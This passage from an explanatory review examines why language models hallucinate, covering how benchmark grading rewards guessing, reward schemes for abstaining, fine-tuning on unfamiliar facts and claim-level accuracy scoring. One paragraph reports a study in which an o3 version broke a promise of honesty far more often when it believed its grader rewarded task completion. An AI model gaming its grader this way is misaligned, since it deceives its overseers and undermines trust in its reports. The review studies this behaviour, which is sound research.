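Even training with the standard reward model, which greatly overestimated answers on unfamiliar topics, led to a smaller share of false claims than supervised fine-tuning. A reward based on facts can therefore help even when the reward model is often wrong. The experiments don't show what happens when the labels reflect people's preferences instead. But they suggest a risk in ordinary preference data, where the preferred answer often comes from a stronger model and may contain details that neither the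 reward model nor the model being trained can judge.

### Grading without human preference

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations would arise and persist even if no one preferred confident prose. They start with a base model that is given a set of statements, half of them true and half random plausible falsehoods. The model can sort them by accepting every statement to which it assigns a high enough probability. If it sorts them badly, it must also generate falsehoods, at a rate of at least roughly twice its sorting error.

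True statements about arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, are especially hard to tell from false ones. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to give wrong dates for at least 20% of birthdays. The argument assumes the base model is calibrated. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would make no errors but would be useless at predicting text.

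Later training could teach the model to withhold these guesses, but Kalai and colleagues point out that most tests reward guessing. A typical test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", which puts the guessing threshold at 0. A model that always guesses will therefore score higher than one that has the same knowledge but sometimes says "I don't know". Nine of the ten widely used tests that Kalai and colleagues examined grade this way. The exception, WildBench, uses a model to rate answers from 1 to 10, but its instructions may still place "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

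"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (Kalai et al.) describes asking DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and telling it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave three different dates, all wrong.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. For example, the instructions could tell the model to answer only if it is more than 90% confident, because a wrong answer loses 9 points, a correct one earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. For a confidence target t, the penalty is t/(1 - t), which is 1 point at 50% and 3 points at 75% (misprinted as 2 in the preprint). They want the main tests to adopt such scoring, because adding a few hallucination tests would not stop the main ones from rewarding lucky guesses.

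*Nature* has since published a version of the study as *Evaluating Large Language Models for Accuracy Incentivizes Hallucinations*. The study proposes "open rubrics" that specify how a response will be scored, according to Georgia Tech's *The Mathematics of AI Safety*.

The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but tests affect a model only if developers use them to choose training methods or use the same scoring as a training reward. The second practice is common. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard method with a right-or-wrong reward as its baseline.

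Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, trained three models with a right-or-wrong reward and, separately, with a reward that penalized errors according to a confidence target in the prompt. They scored both versions with penalties for errors, on a scale where a model that always abstained would get 0.

On TriviaQA, the largest model, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.034 after training with the error penalty and about -0.133 after training with the right-or-wrong reward. All three models scored higher with the error penalty, both on TriviaQA and on NQ-Open, a set of questions taken from Google searches. These results support the claim that right-or-wrong rewards leave models guessing too much. They don't show that such rewards made the models guess more than before training, because the comparison is between two trained versions of each model.

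### What a reward for abstention costs

Rewarding "I don't know" also has a drawback, because a model will sometimes abstain when it would have been right. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), correct answers earn 1 point, wrong ones lose 1, and the reward for abstaining varies. The table shows the results for two small models on MedMCQA, a set of four-option questions from medical entrance exams. Each cell lists the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

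| Reward for abstaining | Guessing threshold | Qwen-3-4B | Granite-3.3-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| -0.5 | 0.25 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 |
| -0.25 | 0.375 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 | 0 / 0 / 100 |

The top row fits the formula well. A random choice among four options has a 25% chance of being right, which is exactly the threshold, so guessing is never worse on average than abstaining, and neither model abstained.

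As the reward for abstaining rose from -0.5 to 0.3, Qwen's wrong answers fell by 29 percentage points and its correct answers by about 13. The tradeoff was less favorable compared with untrained Qwen, which got 65.4% right and 27.3% wrong when offered an "I don't know" option. Training with the highest reward lowered both figures by about 17 points. Granite learned to abstain on every question. Jha and colleagues tested the models on only about 100 questions, so small differences between results mean little.

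A threshold of 0.65 also means that avoiding one wrong answer is worth losing up to about 1.9 correct ones. Qwen lost one correct answer for each wrong answer it avoided, which is a clear gain by that standard. It would be a loss for a user who wants as many correct answers as possible and can easily check them.

Terven and colleagues found a similar trade-off in their main experiments on Qwen3-14B, which used confidence targets of 65% and 85%. On TriviaQA, the original model gave about 45 correct and 34 wrong answers per 100 questions when told the target. After the most successful form of reinforcement learning, it gave about 22 correct and 6 wrong. On NQ-Open, wrong answers fell from 42 to 5 and correct ones from 15 to 5. Only about half of the answers the trained model gave on NQ-Open were right, which is well below either target, so it would have scored better by abstaining every time.

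These figures make the models look somewhat worse than they were. The grading accepted only answers that matched a reference, and a human review of 150 responses found that 40 of those graded as errors were correct. The results also varied between training runs, so Terven and colleagues couldn't establish which form of reinforcement learning worked best.

Terven and colleagues got better results on TriviaQA with a separate selector. They left the original model unchanged and trained a second component to estimate whether each answer was correct, then showed the answer only if the estimate exceeded the target. This gave about 26 correct and 4 or 5 wrong answers per 100 questions, so training a model to abstain is not the only way to reduce guessing and may not be the best one.

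*KARL* (2026) similarly concludes that earlier methods that explicitly reward abstention reduce hallucinations but also make models refuse too often and lose accuracy.

For long answers, *Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) adds 0.4 points for each true claim and subtracts 0.6 for each false one, which sets the same threshold as Kang and colleagues' rewards of 2 and -3. The full training process raised the share of accurate claims in biographies from 45.7% to 65.9%.

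Most of that gain came before the reward for accuracy was applied. An earlier stage, which used DPO to teach the model to attach suitable confidence to each claim, raised accuracy from 49.2% to 64.7%. The later reward added only 1.2 points, though it might have added more if it had come first. Still, the result suggests that a penalty for errors is much more useful once a model can tell which of its claims are doubtful.

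### When the penalty doesn't get through

The guessing threshold describes the best strategy for a given reward, but a model doesn't always learn it in training. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that the model sometimes produces. On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite said "I don't know" in 0.03% of cases before training. After Jha and colleagues trained it with a reward of -0.25 for abstaining, it never abstained. Its wrong answers fell from 54% to 34%, but only because it solved more problems.

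Granite did learn to abstain when it was first fine-tuned on data in which 30% of answers, chosen at random, were "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, it declined 39% of the problems and got 26% wrong, but solved only 35%. So changing the reward may have little effect on a model whose earlier training taught it to always answer.

Another problem is that a common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), can erase the size of the penalty when it rescales rewards by their spread. GRPO samples several responses to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are.

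Say a group of eight responses to a question about Garrow contains six wrong answers and two abstentions. If an error loses 1 point, each abstention gets a training signal of about 1.73 and each error gets about -0.58. If an error loses 9 points, the average and the spread of the scores both grow ninefold, so the signals stay the same. The size of the penalty matters only when a group contains correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. He and colleagues found that such groups were rare and became rarer during training.

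Che and colleagues show that this can make a model start guessing again. When a model rarely answers, so a group contains at most one answer, GRPO treats every penalty as if it were 1 point. A penalty of 4.5 points should make answering worthwhile only when the model has more than an 82% chance of being right, but under GRPO the model would learn to answer whenever that chance exceeded 50%.

He and colleagues removed the division and made the penalties less extreme, and a single model learned to follow different confidence targets given in the prompt. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, a version of Qwen3-4B increased its abstentions from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. An earlier method used the same kind of targets with the standard GRPO calculation, but the targets had little effect.

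A penalty for wrong answers can also make a model stop answering questions it could get right. Che and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on a mix of easy and hard questions on which answering everything would lose points overall. On 500 questions that the model could answer, the median probability that it would do so fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When they forced it to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time.

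The errors on hard questions had made the model less likely to answer any question, even an easy one. Once it almost never answered, training had almost no successful answers to reinforce. The usual penalty for moving away from the original model didn't reverse this, because the penalty's effect weakened at the same time. The average reward rose towards zero, so a developer watching only that number would have seen steady improvement. When Che and colleagues removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the model kept answering the easy ones.

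Granite's total refusal in the medical test fits this explanation. Before this training, it answered about 47% of the questions correctly, well below the 65% threshold set by the highest reward for abstaining. But a larger Qwen model in Che and colleagues' study recovered from its collapse after several thousand steps, and they note that a method called TruthRL reduced hallucinations without runaway refusal. They suggest that TruthRL's training questions may have been easy enough that answering earned more reward overall than abstaining.

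Che and colleagues' own solution is to have the model answer every question during training and report how confident it is. The developer applies a confidence threshold only afterwards, to decide which answers to show. This avoids the collapse because the model keeps producing answers it can learn from.

### Is human preference the cause?

The guessing threshold doesn't depend on whether a person or a program gives the reward. It was 0.2 in the earlier illustration, where the rater missed half of all errors but scored an abstention above an error they noticed. It falls to 0 with a perfect answer key that gives 0 for both errors and abstentions. Replacing raters with automatic checks could therefore encourage more guessing, unless the developer also changes the reward for "I don't know".

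This weakens the claim that human preference is a special cause of hallucination. Preference data can discourage models from making things up if raters or developers consistently rank declining to answer above a false answer, and *KARL* describes earlier methods that train on such pairs. Training on human preferences does harm when raters miss errors or dislike it when a model declines to answer. Raters clearly miss errors, but it is less certain how they treat a model that declines unfamiliar requests.

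Longer reinforcement learning may also make a model more responsive to whatever it believes its grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found that a late version of OpenAI's o3, without safety training, broke a promise to be honest 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the rates were 40% and 24%. However, the tasks involved coding rather than facts the model didn't know.

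A reward based on an answer key is easier to correct than one based on human judgement, because a developer can change the reward for abstaining by editing one number. But most obscure requests, including the one for Garrow's biography, have no answer key, so a model has to apply what it learned from questions with known answers.

That transfer is unreliable. He and colleagues trained their models on mathematics and factual questions that require several steps, then tested them on SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions that the models mostly couldn't answer. On the questions it chose to answer, the larger model's accuracy fell short of the confidence target by an average of 37.2 percentage points with a right-or-wrong reward and 36.8 points with the improved reward. The model abstained more often with the improved reward, but its remaining answers were hardly more reliable. He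 and colleagues attribute this to missing knowledge, which leaves a model little basis for telling the questions it can answer from those it can't.

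## Training on facts the model does not have

Some models guess before any training rewards them for it, as Granite did on open-ended mathematics problems. One possible cause is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. If those answers contain facts the model lacks, it may learn to state things it doesn't know before preference training begins. Preference training would then account for less of the hallucination.

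### Imitating someone who knows more

The AI researcher Leo Gao made this argument in *Behavior Cloning Is Miscalibrated* (2021), before ChatGPT existed. Behavior cloning means training a system to reproduce expert demonstrations, and supervised fine-tuning is one form of it. The problem arises because the expert and the model have different information. A biographer who has read Edith Garrow's obituary can state that she was born in 1904. A model trained to imitate many such biographies learns that they contain plainly stated birth years, and when it doesn't have the year, it can match the style only by guessing.

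Let h stand for whatever the writer knew and the model doesn't. A model that imitates perfectly gives a text x the probability

P(x) = Σ P(x | h) P(h)

where the sum runs over every possible value of h. Sampling from this distribution is equivalent to guessing a value of h and then writing as the expert would after seeing it. If the model finds 20 birth years equally likely, it will be right 5% of the time, but it will sound as sure as the writer who read the obituary.

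Leo Gao worried that the model doesn't report when it fills a gap in its knowledge. A model that knows more than its demonstrator may make the opposite error and learn to ask for information it already has. Greater ability wouldn't solve either problem, because training by imitation never rewards calibration.

In principle, reinforcement learning rewards a model for matching its confidence to its knowledge, because an overconfident model receives less reward on average. But Leo Gao warned that a good reward is hard to design. The usual penalty for moving away from the supervised model also penalizes a correction to the model's confidence as strongly as any other change.

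John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder who led a team working on ChatGPT and RLHF, made a similar case in a talk at UC Berkeley in April 2023. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Schulman compared a model's knowledge to a graph of connected facts, and fine-tuning to learning how to turn those facts into answers. If the graph already includes the fact that *Star Wars* is science fiction, training the model to say so teaches it to answer from facts it has. But if the graph doesn't include the film *Solo*, training the model to give that title when asked for the Han Solo spin-off teaches it to answer even when it lacks the facts.

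People who write training examples usually can't tell which of these they are doing. Schulman expected the same problem when one model learns from another's answers, and predicted that a small model trained on ChatGPT's output would hallucinate more often.

Schulman also claimed that reinforcement learning could fix this problem. Models seem able to estimate whether they know the answer to a simple question. Supervised examples can teach them how to express doubt, and reinforcement learning can teach them when. The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg (2023) explains in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that this might work because reinforcement learning scores answers the model wrote itself. Invented answers are usually wrong, so they should earn low scores in the long run.

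That reasoning assumes that the scores reflect the errors. Schulman acknowledged that raters often lack the information to check a claim, and that RLHF relies on "what's convincing, what sounds right". OpenAI's reward model also learned only which of two answers raters preferred, and that preference is a poor guide to how much more accurate one answer was. The proposed fix therefore depends on raters' ability to check claims, which they most clearly lack when a request is obscure.

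Readers of Goldberg's post raised two objections. One was that fine-tuning might teach the model the missing fact, since training on "Solo" makes "Solo" a more likely answer. The other was that OpenAI's results for InstructGPT showed less hallucination after supervised fine-tuning than after RLHF. But those results concerned tasks such as summarization, so they are weak evidence about questions that require facts the model lacks.

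### Correct answers that teach guessing

Kang and colleagues tested the imitation argument by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on trivia questions, with answers to imitate and no reward. They prepared three sets of training data:

- every question had its correct answer;
- questions unfamiliar to the base model had the answer "I don't know", and the rest had correct answers;
- the same number of questions had the answer "I don't know", but the researchers chose them at random.

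As the test questions became less familiar, a model trained only on correct answers gave more wrong answers, while a model trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions gave that response more often. When the labels were random, the model's behavior didn't depend on how familiar the question was. Adding admissions of ignorance to the training data therefore works only if they are paired with questions the model can't answer.

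In a multiple-choice experiment, Kang and colleagues showed that a model's answers to unfamiliar questions follow the mix of answers in its unfamiliar training examples. In one version, the correct answer to unfamiliar training questions was B half the time and C the other half. On unfamiliar test questions, the model's predictions moved towards an even split between B and C, whatever the right answer was. In the other version, the correct answers to unfamiliar training questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, and so were the predictions. Familiar training questions had evenly spread answers in both versions, so they can't explain the difference.

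Supervised fine-tuning should produce this result. The training penalty for each example is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the target answer. If half the targets are B and half are C, and the model can't predict which questions have which, giving each of the four letters a 25% chance results in a penalty of ln 4, or about 1.39, per question. Giving B and C 50% each lowers the penalty to ln 2, or about 0.69. For birth years, the equivalent is naming a year common among the people in the training examples.

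These experiments support Schulman's account of why models guess, since every answer in the first dataset was true. They also suggest that supervised fine-tuning can teach a model when to abstain, without reinforcement learning, if the developer knows which questions are unfamiliar to the model. This is easier to determine for a trivia question than for a biography, which may mix facts the model knows with facts it doesn't.

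### Slow to learn, harmful once learned

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) found that fine-tuning can teach a model facts it lacks, but slowly, and that the model then makes more mistakes about facts it already had.

They used short questions about people, places and works, such as where someone was born or who founded a company. To find out which facts Google's PaLM 2-S base model had, they gave it each question with ten different sets of four solved examples. For each set, they recorded the model's top answer, generated by choosing the most probable next piece of text at every step, and 16 answers sampled with some randomness. They then sorted the questions into four groups.

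| Group | How the base model answered | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Top answer always correct | 24% |
| Maybe known | Top answer sometimes correct | 23% |
| Weakly known | Top answer never correct, but some sampled answers correct | 17% |
| Unknown | No correct answers | 36% |

Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned the model on datasets of 6,142 questions, varying the share whose answers it didn't already know from none to all. The test questions were about different people and places, so new facts from training couldn't help the model answer them.

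The model learned the unknown examples much more slowly than the known ones. Its test accuracy peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown examples made almost no difference at that point. After 50 passes, when the model had learned all the examples, it did clearly worse when trained with the unknown examples than without them.

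A linear formula described most of the variation in test accuracy:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K - 8.3U

Here K is the number of known examples the model has learned, divided by the size of the dataset, and U is the same for unknown examples. If half the dataset is unknown, learning that half should lower accuracy by about 4 percentage points. When half the dataset was unknown in the experiment, accuracy fell from a peak of 43.0% to 38.8% after full training. Unknown examples also lowered accuracy on kinds of questions that weren't in the training data, though each example lowered it by less.

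The damage was much greater when all the training examples were unknown. The model's accuracy on highly known questions, which the base model had answered correctly with every set of examples, fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% after full training.

These errors concern familiar facts, so they aren't direct evidence about unfamiliar requests. The model answered every test question unless Gekhman and colleagues taught it to say "I don't know", and it got nearly all the unknown ones wrong however long they trained it. The experiment therefore can't show whether training on new facts made the model more willing to guess. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that it did, because errors spread to unrelated kinds of questions, but they acknowledge that the model may instead have forgotten some answers. They did not try to distinguish between these explanations.

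Their test of relabelling is more relevant. They replaced the answers to unknown questions in the half-and-half mixture with "I don't know". At the best stopping point, wrong answers per 100 test questions fell from 57 to about 22, while correct ones fell from 43 to about 36. That is about five fewer wrong answers for each correct one lost. Further training no longer reduced accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer, which stayed at 61.8%. This agrees with the results of Kang and colleagues, who used a different model.

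Stopping training early is a simpler remedy, but Gekhman and colleagues note that it may work less well when a developer trains a model on many tasks at once, because each task may have a different best stopping point. They tested only one model, and only on short answers.

### Guessing or forgetting?

More recent experiments have examined why learning new facts damages a model's knowledge of old ones. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues argued in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) that the main cause is interference, in which storing a new fact disturbs similar facts already in the model.

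The first experiment reproduced the earlier result with a small model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The model's accuracy on facts it already knew well, but that were not in the training data, rose to 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned new facts. When the training data contained only known facts, accuracy stayed high.

Kaplan and colleagues then compared interference with two other explanations. If the model had learned a general habit of answering regardless of what it knew, any set of new facts should do similar harm. If it was running out of capacity to store facts, the harm should depend on how many it had to store. To test these predictions, they invented places and assigned each to a real country. They gave some places names made from parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and gave others random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee".

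The model learned both kinds completely. With a million new facts, the realistic names reduced accuracy on real places by 39 points, while random identifiers never reduced it by more than 4. Kaplan and colleagues also tried mixtures of the two, using 10,000 new facts each time. They measured how similar the base model's internal representations of the invented names were to those of real cities, on a scale where 1 means that two representations point in the same direction.

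| Type of name | Similarity to real cities | Loss of accuracy on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Realistic name with two parts replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Realistic name with one part replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic name | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Kaplan and colleagues explain this pattern with a simplified model of memory. Each place has a "key", a list of numbers that represents it, and the memory links keys to countries. Suppose the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece. The update also changes the score for "Greece" when someone asks about Milan, by an amount proportional to

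(size of the push towards Greece) × (overlap between the keys for Bergadena and Milan)

If the score for Greece overtakes the score for Italy, the model gets Milan wrong. The effects of different new facts on these scores partly cancel out, so their combined effect grows with the square root of the product of the number of facts and the average squared overlap between keys. A hundred times as many facts have about ten times the effect, but the total stays small if the keys barely overlap. The theory predicts which kinds of facts will do more damage, but not exactly how much.

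This is good evidence that a general habit of guessing doesn't explain the lost knowledge, but much weaker evidence that models don't acquire such a habit. Kaplan and colleagues counted a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model had answered the question correctly before fine-tuning. Their tests wouldn't detect a model that remembered where Milan is but learned to make up a birthday for Garrow. In the earlier study, Gekhman and colleagues had avoided invented facts because these might behave differently from real ones.

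The damage seems avoidable. Kaplan and colleagues trained the model briefly on known facts, saved a copy, and then penalized later changes that moved its predictions away from the copy's. The drop in performance on known facts shrank from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts. They note that RLHF uses a related penalty for moving away from an earlier model. That penalty might therefore protect some of a model's knowledge during preference training, though they didn't test this.

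Ordinary fine-tuning data did less harm than the concentrated sets of new facts. Kaplan and colleagues trained the same model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general dataset of instructions and answers. Accuracy on known facts ended 7.4 points below its peak, but only 2.6 points below the base model's.

A model can forget facts even when it isn't trained on new ones. Li, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Gradual Learning*, trained two models only on facts they partly knew. Afterward, about 9% of the facts that Qwen2-7B had known well tested as weakly known or unknown, compared with about 1% for LLaMA3-8B. Some of these changes came from random variation between tests.

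A wrong answer also doesn't prove that the model has lost the fact. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, university and subject of study. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B the facts about 2,000 of these people, then fine-tuned it to answer questions about half of those 2,000 and kept the other half for testing. In some versions, they replaced one type of fact in the fine-tuning data, such as subjects of study, with facts about the remaining 1,000 people, whom the model had never encountered.

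The model's accuracy on that type of question fell by more than half, even though it had already learned the facts in the test. Accuracy on other types fell less. Even a few unknown facts severely reduced accuracy if the training data contained no known facts of the same type. When known facts of that type remained, accuracy declined gradually at first and fell sharply only once unknown facts dominated.

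Dang and colleagues then looked at attention, the mechanism that determines how much weight a model gives each part of its input. After training on unknown people, the model gave less weight to the person's name in the question and relied more on the surrounding words. Penalizing changes in the attention layers' output prevented much of the performance loss on the affected type of question.

In another test, Dang and colleagues trained the model on unknown facts and then on known ones, which made up the last fifth of the data. This brought accuracy almost back to the level of a model trained only on known facts. Mixing the same examples throughout training worked less well. The known facts were about different people from those in the test, so they couldn't have retaught the missing answers. The model must have kept much of that knowledge but had trouble using it.

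This falls between guessing and forgetting. A model that gives little weight to the name can still detect that the answer should be a subject of study and supply a common one, much like the blind guesses in Kang and colleagues' experiments. The damage also spread mainly through similar wording, with performance falling by 16.6% on tasks with similar wording but a different meaning and by 6.7% on tasks with the same meaning but different wording.

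Kaplan and colleagues accept that some of the losses they measured may also be failures of recall. The cause makes little difference to a user when the model gets a familiar fact wrong. It matters more when a request goes beyond what the model knows, because protecting existing knowledge can't supply the missing answer and the model still has to learn to abstain.

### New facts in preference pairs

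Gekhman and colleagues suggested that DPO might cause similar problems, because the preferred answers can also contain new facts. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reports evidence of this from a small experiment with biographies.

They had the Llama 2 7B base model write biographies of 500 people, sometimes without reference text and sometimes with relevant text retrieved by a search system. They then trained models on these biographies and tested them on writing biographies of 183 people without retrieval. They measured factual precision with FActScore. The table also shows the average number of true and false claims per biography.

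| Model | Factual precision | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model from memory | 39.1% | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Base model with retrieved text | 55.4% | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on biographies from memory | 37.9% | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on biographies with retrieval | 35.7% | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO on biographies from memory, ranked by factual precision | 41.6% | 15.4 | 20.7 |
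| DPO preferring biographies with retrieval to those from memory | 23.5% | 12.7 | 34.9 |

The biographies with retrieval were much more accurate, but training on them made the model less accurate. The difference was 2.2 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning, too small to mean much with 183 people, and about 18 points after DPO.

Lin, Gao and colleagues think the biographies generated with retrieval contained information the model didn't have, so training on them encouraged it to produce unfamiliar details. DPO may have made this worse because it trains a model to exaggerate the differences between preferred and rejected answers. If the biographies generated with retrieval had more specific details, the model could learn to write more details without learning the facts behind them. This explanation fits the finding that DPO added about 11 false claims and no true ones compared with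 supervised fine-tuning on the same kind of biography.

The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the two DPO datasets differed in how the researchers chose the preferred answers as well as in where the answers came from. They also used FActScore both to rank the training pairs for the more successful model and to grade its results. Still, the fall to 23.5% is large, and the researchers designed a training method for general instructions to address this problem.

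This problem can occur even when raters recognize errors. A careful rater with a good encyclopedia would probably prefer the biographies written with retrieval, because more of their claims are true. Training on that preference with DPO could still make the model hallucinate more, since it learns from the text of the preferred answer and has no access to the encyclopedia. Better raters wouldn't help, nor would a rule that always puts truth above style.

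Developers who take preferred answers from a stronger model run a similar risk. For example, the model-written preferred answers in OLMo 3's DPO data may contain many facts that OLMo 3 lacks. The effect could be smaller than in the biography experiment, because general preference data include many requests that don't depend on obscure facts.

The risk is lower when a model learns from judgements of its own answers. When it doesn't know a fact, it can get it right only by luck, so if the reward penalizes errors, it will penalize most of the model's guesses. DPO on biographies the model had written raised factual precision from 37.9% to 41.6%, and Kang and colleagues got more accurate biographies from reinforcement learning than from supervised fine-tuning. Both results support Schulman's claim that feedback can repair some of the damage from imitation. But in both cases the feedback originally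 came from a program that checked facts, not from raters' preferences.

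## Measuring factual accuracy apart from preference

By counting true and false claims, Lin, Gao and colleagues found that one kind of DPO had made biographies less accurate. Developers often report a *win rate* instead, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers one model's answer to another's. A win rate can't show whether a model has become more truthful, because it also depends on what the judge can check. A single hallucination rate also can't show this, because it leaves out either the questions the model declined or the ones it got right.

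### One hundred unfamiliar questions

Suppose a researcher asks a model the same 100 unfamiliar questions before and after preference training, with these invented results.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 30 | 36 |
| Wrong answers | 30 | 54 |
| Declined | 40 | 10 |
| Accuracy (right answers per question) | 30% | 36% |
| Wrong answers per question | 30% | 54% |
| Wrong answers per attempt | 50% | 60% |

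The developer could correctly report that accuracy rose by six points, even though wrong answers nearly doubled. The error rate per attempt makes the change look milder than the error rate per question does, because the extra right answers partly offset the extra wrong ones.

Suppose that after training, the model gave the same answers as before to the 60 questions it had already attempted. In that case, training turned 30 refusals into 6 right answers and 24 wrong ones. If a right answer is worth 1 point, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer -w, the change is worth 6 - 24w points. It is an improvement only if w is below 0.25, meaning that a wrong answer harms the user less than a quarter as much as a right answer helps. That may be true for someone collecting leads to check in a library, but it is unlikely to be true for someone who will copy the answers into a family history.

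Two hypothetical judges compare the two sets of answers, choosing at random when the answers are the same. The first, who can't check facts and always prefers an answer to a refusal, picks the trained model on all 30 changed questions and half of the other 70, for a win rate of 65%. The second, who knows the facts and prefers a refusal to an error, picks it on only 6 of the 30 and half of the other 70, for a win rate of 41%.

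The first judge would also have produced a win rate of 65% if all 30 new answers had been right, so even a high win rate may reflect new knowledge, new guesses or a mixture of the two. Real raters fall somewhere between the two judges, and Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers came close to the first when they read assertive prose.

### Counting the claims in a long answer

A biography usually mixes true and false claims, so a single verdict on the whole text would be of little use. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, grade it claim by claim:

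1. Ask the model for a biography and set aside any response that declines.
2. Split the text into "atomic facts", short statements that each carry one piece of information. "Garrow, born in 1904, studied in Glasgow" becomes one claim about her birth and another about her education.
3. Check each claim against a chosen source, such as Wikipedia, and mark whether the source supports it.
4. Divide the number of supported claims by the total, then average the result over all the biographies.

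Splitting sentences into claims matters because ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 claims on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported claims with unsupported ones. The method treats all claims as equally important, as does *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version. A wrong date of death therefore lowers the score no more than a wrong credit for a minor film.

The final average gives every biography the same weight, whatever its length. If one biography has 4 claims, all true, and another has 60, of which 24 are true, their scores are 100% and 40% and the average is 70%. But only 28 of the 64 claims, or 44%, are true. A model that writes briefly about people it has accurate information about, and at length about people it doesn't, will score higher on this average than on the percentage of all claims that are true.

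For their first results, Min and colleagues paid people about $4 per biography to check biographies of 183 subjects. The early 2023 version of ChatGPT had a factual precision of 58.3%. Its precision fell from 80% for the subjects most common in training text to 16% for the rarest.

Precision doesn't measure how much a model writes. In a larger automatic comparison, GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar precision, but GPT-4 made about 61 claims per biography and ChatGPT 37. GPT-4's biographies therefore contained roughly 60% more true claims and 60% more false ones. Two open models, Vicuna 13B and Alpaca 13B, were also close in precision, but Vicuna made about 51 claims per biography and Alpaca 17. Vicuna also declined nearly a quarter of the requests, while Alpaca declined none.

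Researchers need to report precision together with the numbers of true and false claims. A model can reach perfect precision by writing only that Edith Garrow was an engineer, and it can avoid all false claims by writing nothing. It can also increase its number of true claims by writing more claims overall, both true and false. Min and colleagues recommend reporting precision with the abstention rate and the average number of claims, from which readers can roughly estimate the numbers of true and false claims.

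Even these figures can miss a serious omission. Min and colleagues give the example of a short biography of Mary I of England that ends with her being excluded from the succession and declared illegitimate. It may contain no false claim, but it leaves out how she regained her place and became queen.

Length also affects precision directly. In the human-checked biographies from all three systems, claims near the end were much less accurate than claims near the beginning. Min and colleagues suggest that models usually begin with facts common in the training text, such as nationality and profession, and that early errors lead to later ones. If preference training makes answers longer, precision may therefore fall even when the opening paragraph is as accurate as before. Users would still get more false claims, but the cause would be the added length, and a word limit might prevent the increase.

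### Errors in the checking

Human checkers are expensive, so Min and colleagues built an automatic one. It finds relevant Wikipedia passages and gives them to a language model, which classifies each claim as true or false. The table shows the factual precision that different checkers found in biographies from three systems, one of which, Perplexity AI, uses web search.

| Checker | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | Perplexity AI |
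|---|---|---|---|
| People using Wikipedia | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| ChatGPT without Wikipedia | 82.1% | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| ChatGPT with Wikipedia passages | 47.6% | 65.1% | 72.3% |
| LLaMA 7B with Wikipedia passages and a second test | 41.1% | 58.7% | 61.6% |

The second test in the bottom row estimates how well the words of a claim fit the text of Wikipedia, and a claim has to pass both tests. This checker came within two points of the human result for InstructGPT and ChatGPT but was almost ten points too low for Perplexity. Because the size of the error depends on which system wrote the text, it may not cancel out in a before-and-after comparison. If training changes a model's style, the checker may register a change in accuracy that didn't happen.

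A checker can also get the average right while misjudging many individual claims. ChatGPT judged single claims better than LLaMA did, but it mostly erred by accepting unsupported claims, which pushed the average up. LLaMA erred in both directions, so its mistakes largely cancelled out. A checker like LLaMA is good enough for comparing models but less suitable for training them, because each misjudged claim trains the model on a wrong judgment.

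A claim marked "unsupported" isn't always false. Min and colleagues examined 30 of Perplexity's claims that people had marked this way. Three of the marks were mistakes, typically because the subject's own page didn't mention the fact. For example, Wikipedia's page about *Românul* supported the claim that Zamfir Arbore had worked there, but the page about Arbore didn't. Another seven claims were missing from pages that should have mentioned them if they were true. A claim's absence is reasonable evidence that it's false when the subject is a film star with a long page, but much weaker evidence when the subject's page has three sentences.

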